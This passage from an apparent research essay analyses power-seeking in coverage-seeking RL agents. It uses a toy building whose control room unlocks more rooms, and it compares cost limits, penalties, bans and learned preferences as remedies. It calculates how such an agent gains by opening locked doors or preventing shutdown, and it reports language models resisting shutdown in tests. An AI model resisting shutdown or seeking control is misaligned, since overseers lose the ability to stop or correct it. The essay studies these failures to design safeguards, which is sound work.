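A limit on time can't do much here, because the agent needs to visit the control room only once. In a run of 1,000 steps, one visit takes 0.1% of the time, so a 5% limit allows fifty visits. Even with a limit of 0.1% and no time in the hazards, the agent can reach a state entropy of 3.69 nats, compared with 2.30 if the doors stay locked.

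A limit of 0.01% allows the agent an average of 0.1 visits per run. If it maximises the entropy of visits averaged over runs, it opens the doors in one run out of ten and spends almost all of that run behind them. The same limit on a hazard would keep the agent's time there to a tenth of a step per run on average, but here the agent spends an average of about 100 steps per run in the locked rooms.

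Penalties have the same problem. For an agent that maximises the entropy of a single 1,000-step run, the first step into a hazard is worth about 0.006 nats, so a slightly larger penalty keeps it out. Entering the control room is worth 1.39 nats, roughly 250 times as much, so the same penalty would not keep the agent out of there. The penalty depends on the time spent in a state, but one step in the control room affects the remaining 999.

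### Charging for what follows

The designer could also put costs on the thirty locked rooms. With a combined 5% limit on all the costly rooms, the agent spends 4.7% of its time in the control room and beyond, down from 72%. But it still opens the doors in every run, and the designer has to know which rooms are behind them. If the designer misses ten of the thirty, the agent spends 47.5% of its time in those ten.

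A better option is to assign a cost to every step on which the doors are open, wherever the agent is. The state must then record whether the doors are open, because otherwise the cost would depend on the past. With a 5% limit, an agent that follows the same plan in every run waits until 50 steps remain before opening the doors. An agent that can vary its behaviour between runs can open them at the start of one run in twenty. Both agents use the whole allowance, as entropy maximisers do whenever a limit binds.

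This works if the effects of a run end with the run. A simulator locks the doors again before the next run. In a real building, unless someone closed them, the doors would stay open, and opening them with 50 steps left would incur a higher cost than the calculation assumes.

### Banning the control room

An almost-sure ban on entering the control room keeps the doors locked because it doesn't allow even occasional visits. The agent covers the first twelve rooms and loses 1.28 nats of entropy. If the agent could enter the control room by accident from every other room, though, no policy would satisfy the ban.

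The ban also depends on the designer knowing every way to open the doors. If an unmarked maintenance panel in another room also opens them, banning the control room makes almost no difference, because the agent uses the panel instead.

Wolf and colleagues' closeness constraint doesn't need such a list. If the reference policy never goes behind the locked doors, the agent can't either, whichever panel opens them.

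### Penalising new abilities

A relative reachability penalty applies only to lost states, so opening the doors incurs no penalty. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gained abilities, which seems to be what is needed here, but when its auxiliary goals have a discount factor close to 1, the penalty for opening the doors is nearly the same as for walking around.

Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every room a random reward between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99. The penalty is then about 0.0046 times the penalty weight for entering the control room, and 0.0034 times the weight for stepping from one ordinary room to another. The penalty for entering is small because it compares entering now with doing nothing for one step, and an agent that does nothing could still enter on the next step. A weight of about 300 would outweigh the benefit of opening the doors, but each ordinary step would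 then incur a penalty of about 1 nat, so the agent would never leave its first room.

Auxiliary goals work much better here if each one rewards being in a particular room on the next step. Before the agent enters the control room, it can satisfy any of 13 such goals, and afterwards any of all 43. The penalty for entering is therefore 30/13, or about 2.3, times the penalty weight, while ordinary steps incur no penalty. If the designer computes entropy separately for each run, a weight above about 0.6 keeps the doors locked.

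These short-sighted goals would not capture any effect if the doors opened ten steps after the agent entered. The designer needs a horizon long enough to include the effects of gaining control but too short for the agent to count on gaining it later. Choosing that horizon requires knowing roughly how control works in the environment.

### Asking people which behaviour they prefer

Another remedy is to learn the danger signal from human judgements. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) introduces HaSD, a method for agents that learn diverse skills without a task. A person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward that scores the preferred segments higher, and the agent maximises its diversity reward plus this learned reward times a weight.

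In the test, a controller chose among the skills to reach random goals in a simulated room with four hazardous areas. The table compares HaSD with LSD, which does the same kind of skill learning without preferences, and with a method that first learns the preferred behaviour and then diversifies it.

| Method | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
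| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD cut the cost by 44% and reached almost as many goals, although the controller had no information about the hazards. The cost was still well above zero, as one would expect when the reward is weighted but the cost has no limit. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were no better aligned than those of LSD. Hussonnois and colleagues generated most of the preferences from a formula. They also spent an hour making 1,400 judgements themselves, and got similar but noisier results.

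None of their hazards resembles a control room, which would be much harder to learn from comparisons. If the agent enters it once in 1,000 steps and each segment lasts 50 steps, about one segment in twenty includes a visit. Forty comparisons of two segments each would therefore include around four visits. The person would also have to realise that the visit mattered, and the learned penalty for that one step would have to exceed 1.3 to 1.4 nats.

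HaSD first trains the agent to maximise diversity alone, because early behaviour is too incoherent to be worth judging. A coverage-seeking agent trained this way would probably have opened the doors before anyone gave feedback. But human feedback, unlike a fixed list of costs, can cover problems that a designer didn't anticipate, such as doors standing open.

### Shutdown as a trap

Switching an agent off puts it in a state it can't leave, so the earlier results on traps apply. A state-entropy maximiser with a deadline or a discount factor only postpones shutdown, but one in a single endless run avoids it. A path-entropy maximiser also almost always avoids it if shutdown leaves the agent only one action. Avoiding a crater or a locked room is good, but avoiding shutdown means resisting the people who want to turn the agent off.

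If shutdown counts as a 44th state, the agent maximizes its entropy over a 1,000-step run by switching itself off with about 23 steps left. If someone switches it off after 500 steps, it spends half the run in one state, which lowers its entropy from 3.78 nats to 2.57. Preventing the early shutdown would therefore add 1.21 nats, almost as much as opening the doors. If one visit to another room disabled the switch, a limit on hazard time wouldn't discourage that visit either.

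The designer can remove most of this incentive by ending the run at shutdown and computing entropy only over the steps before it. An agent that has visited all 43 rooms equally often by step 500 then has the maximum entropy of 3.76 nats and gains nothing by continuing. The agent has a reason to resist shutdown only while it still has rooms to visit.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes another approach, in which Cullen and colleagues train agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts. The researchers measure neutrality by the entropy of the run's length, so a fully neutral agent makes every possible length equally likely. The agents were trained in small grids, where they collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The trained agents were close to neutral and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

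Thorstad objects that neutrality about run length can greatly reduce performance. A neutral agent doesn't choose a longer run more often even if it offers many more coins, and the loss has no upper limit. The objection is weaker for a coverage-seeking agent, because its entropy can't exceed ln 43 however long it runs, and one full tour is enough to reach that. Neutral coverage-seeking agents might therefore lose little, although nobody appears to have trained one.

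### What the theorems leave open

Turner predicts in his thesis that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference from the theorem to such a catastrophe. An agent may benefit from more power, but not enough to justify harming people to get it. Most people would like more money, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. The inference to catastrophe needs further premises about what else the agent values and how much power it would pursue.

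Thorstad argues that shuffled rewards are weak evidence about any particular agent, because that agent has specific goals. This is a good objection to arguments from shuffled rewards, but the building example doesn't rely on one, because the agent's objective is known. He also argues that an agent may care about human welfare. An agent that maximizes only state entropy has no such concern, so any restraint has to come from the constraints.

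The same goes for his reply on shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent that cares about outcomes can treat a request to switch off as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, but an entropy maximiser can treat it only as evidence about how much time it has left.

The mathematics supports Thorstad on how much power the agent would pursue. A run of T steps can't have more than ln T nats of entropy, so an agent that maximises the entropy of a single 1,000-step run gains nothing from access to more than 1,000 states. Without that ceiling, the agent always gains from more states, and each doubling adds 0.69 nats. But thirty extra rooms add only 0.00003 nats if the agent can already visit a million.

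Thorstad's Dreamland example suggests a remedy that works surprisingly well for a coverage-seeking agent. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions should then favour Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent treats all those states as equivalent, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

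An entropy maximiser counts states literally, so Dreamland would attract it. With 1,000 Dreamland states available, opening the doors is worth 0.03 nats instead of 1.28 under the averaged objective, and nothing for a single 1,000-step run. But under the averaged objective the agent spends 96% of its time in Dreamland, which defeats the purpose of exploring the building.

The building is also a deliberately simple example. It shows that hazard limits do not remove the incentive, but it does not show that real environments contain such a control room, that a trained agent would find it, or that anyone would lose anything if it did. Thorstad asks for further premises of this kind.

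### What trained agents have done

The closest experiment with trained agents used empowerment instead of state entropy. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to learn many distinguishable skills and another to seek states from which the agent could carry out more of them. Without any reward from Crafter, a simulated survival game, the agent gathered wood and other materials, built a crafting table, made tools, put up a shelter against enemies and fought or avoided them. After a billion steps, it unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method. An agent rewarded only for staying alive didn't learn the more complex crafting.

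This is good evidence that an agent without a task can learn to gather resources because they give it more options. It isn't evidence about state entropy, which rewards visiting states rather than being able to reach them. The experiment also had no cost limit. Ji and colleagues found that behavior depended on the variables used to define empowerment. A simulated ant went to the middle of an arena when they defined empowerment over everything in it, and to a ball when they defined it over the ball's position.

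*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such effects from skill learning. It proves bounds that link the diversity of an agent's skills to how strongly its choice of goal affects where it ends up, which is a measure of control. The result doesn't extend to state entropy, because an agent that a random mechanism moves to a different room on every step has high state entropy but no control.

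Tests of language models address power-seeking more directly, but those models weren't trained for coverage. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports signs of power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks when frontier models had access to a computer system, and in fewer after correcting for scoring errors. In a shutdown test that Thorstad reviews, three of thirteen models kept working in 88% to 95% of runs after a warning that the next step would shut them down. In a later test on three leading models, explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance.

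*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions about training, and reinforcement learning in small grids. The list doesn't include maximising state entropy under a cost limit. Nobody appears to have trained an entropy maximiser in an environment where one state unlocks others, with or without a limit, so all the figures for the building are calculated. A trained agent may behave differently, and Turner and Tadepalli note that training on a reward doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues that reward in new situations.

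The experiment would take little compute, because a grid with hazards, a switch and some locked rooms is no harder to simulate than the environments in which Yang and Spaan tested CEM. Researchers would record how often the agent uses the switch as they tighten the hazard limit, then repeat the test with a cost on the switch, a cost on open doors and a ban.
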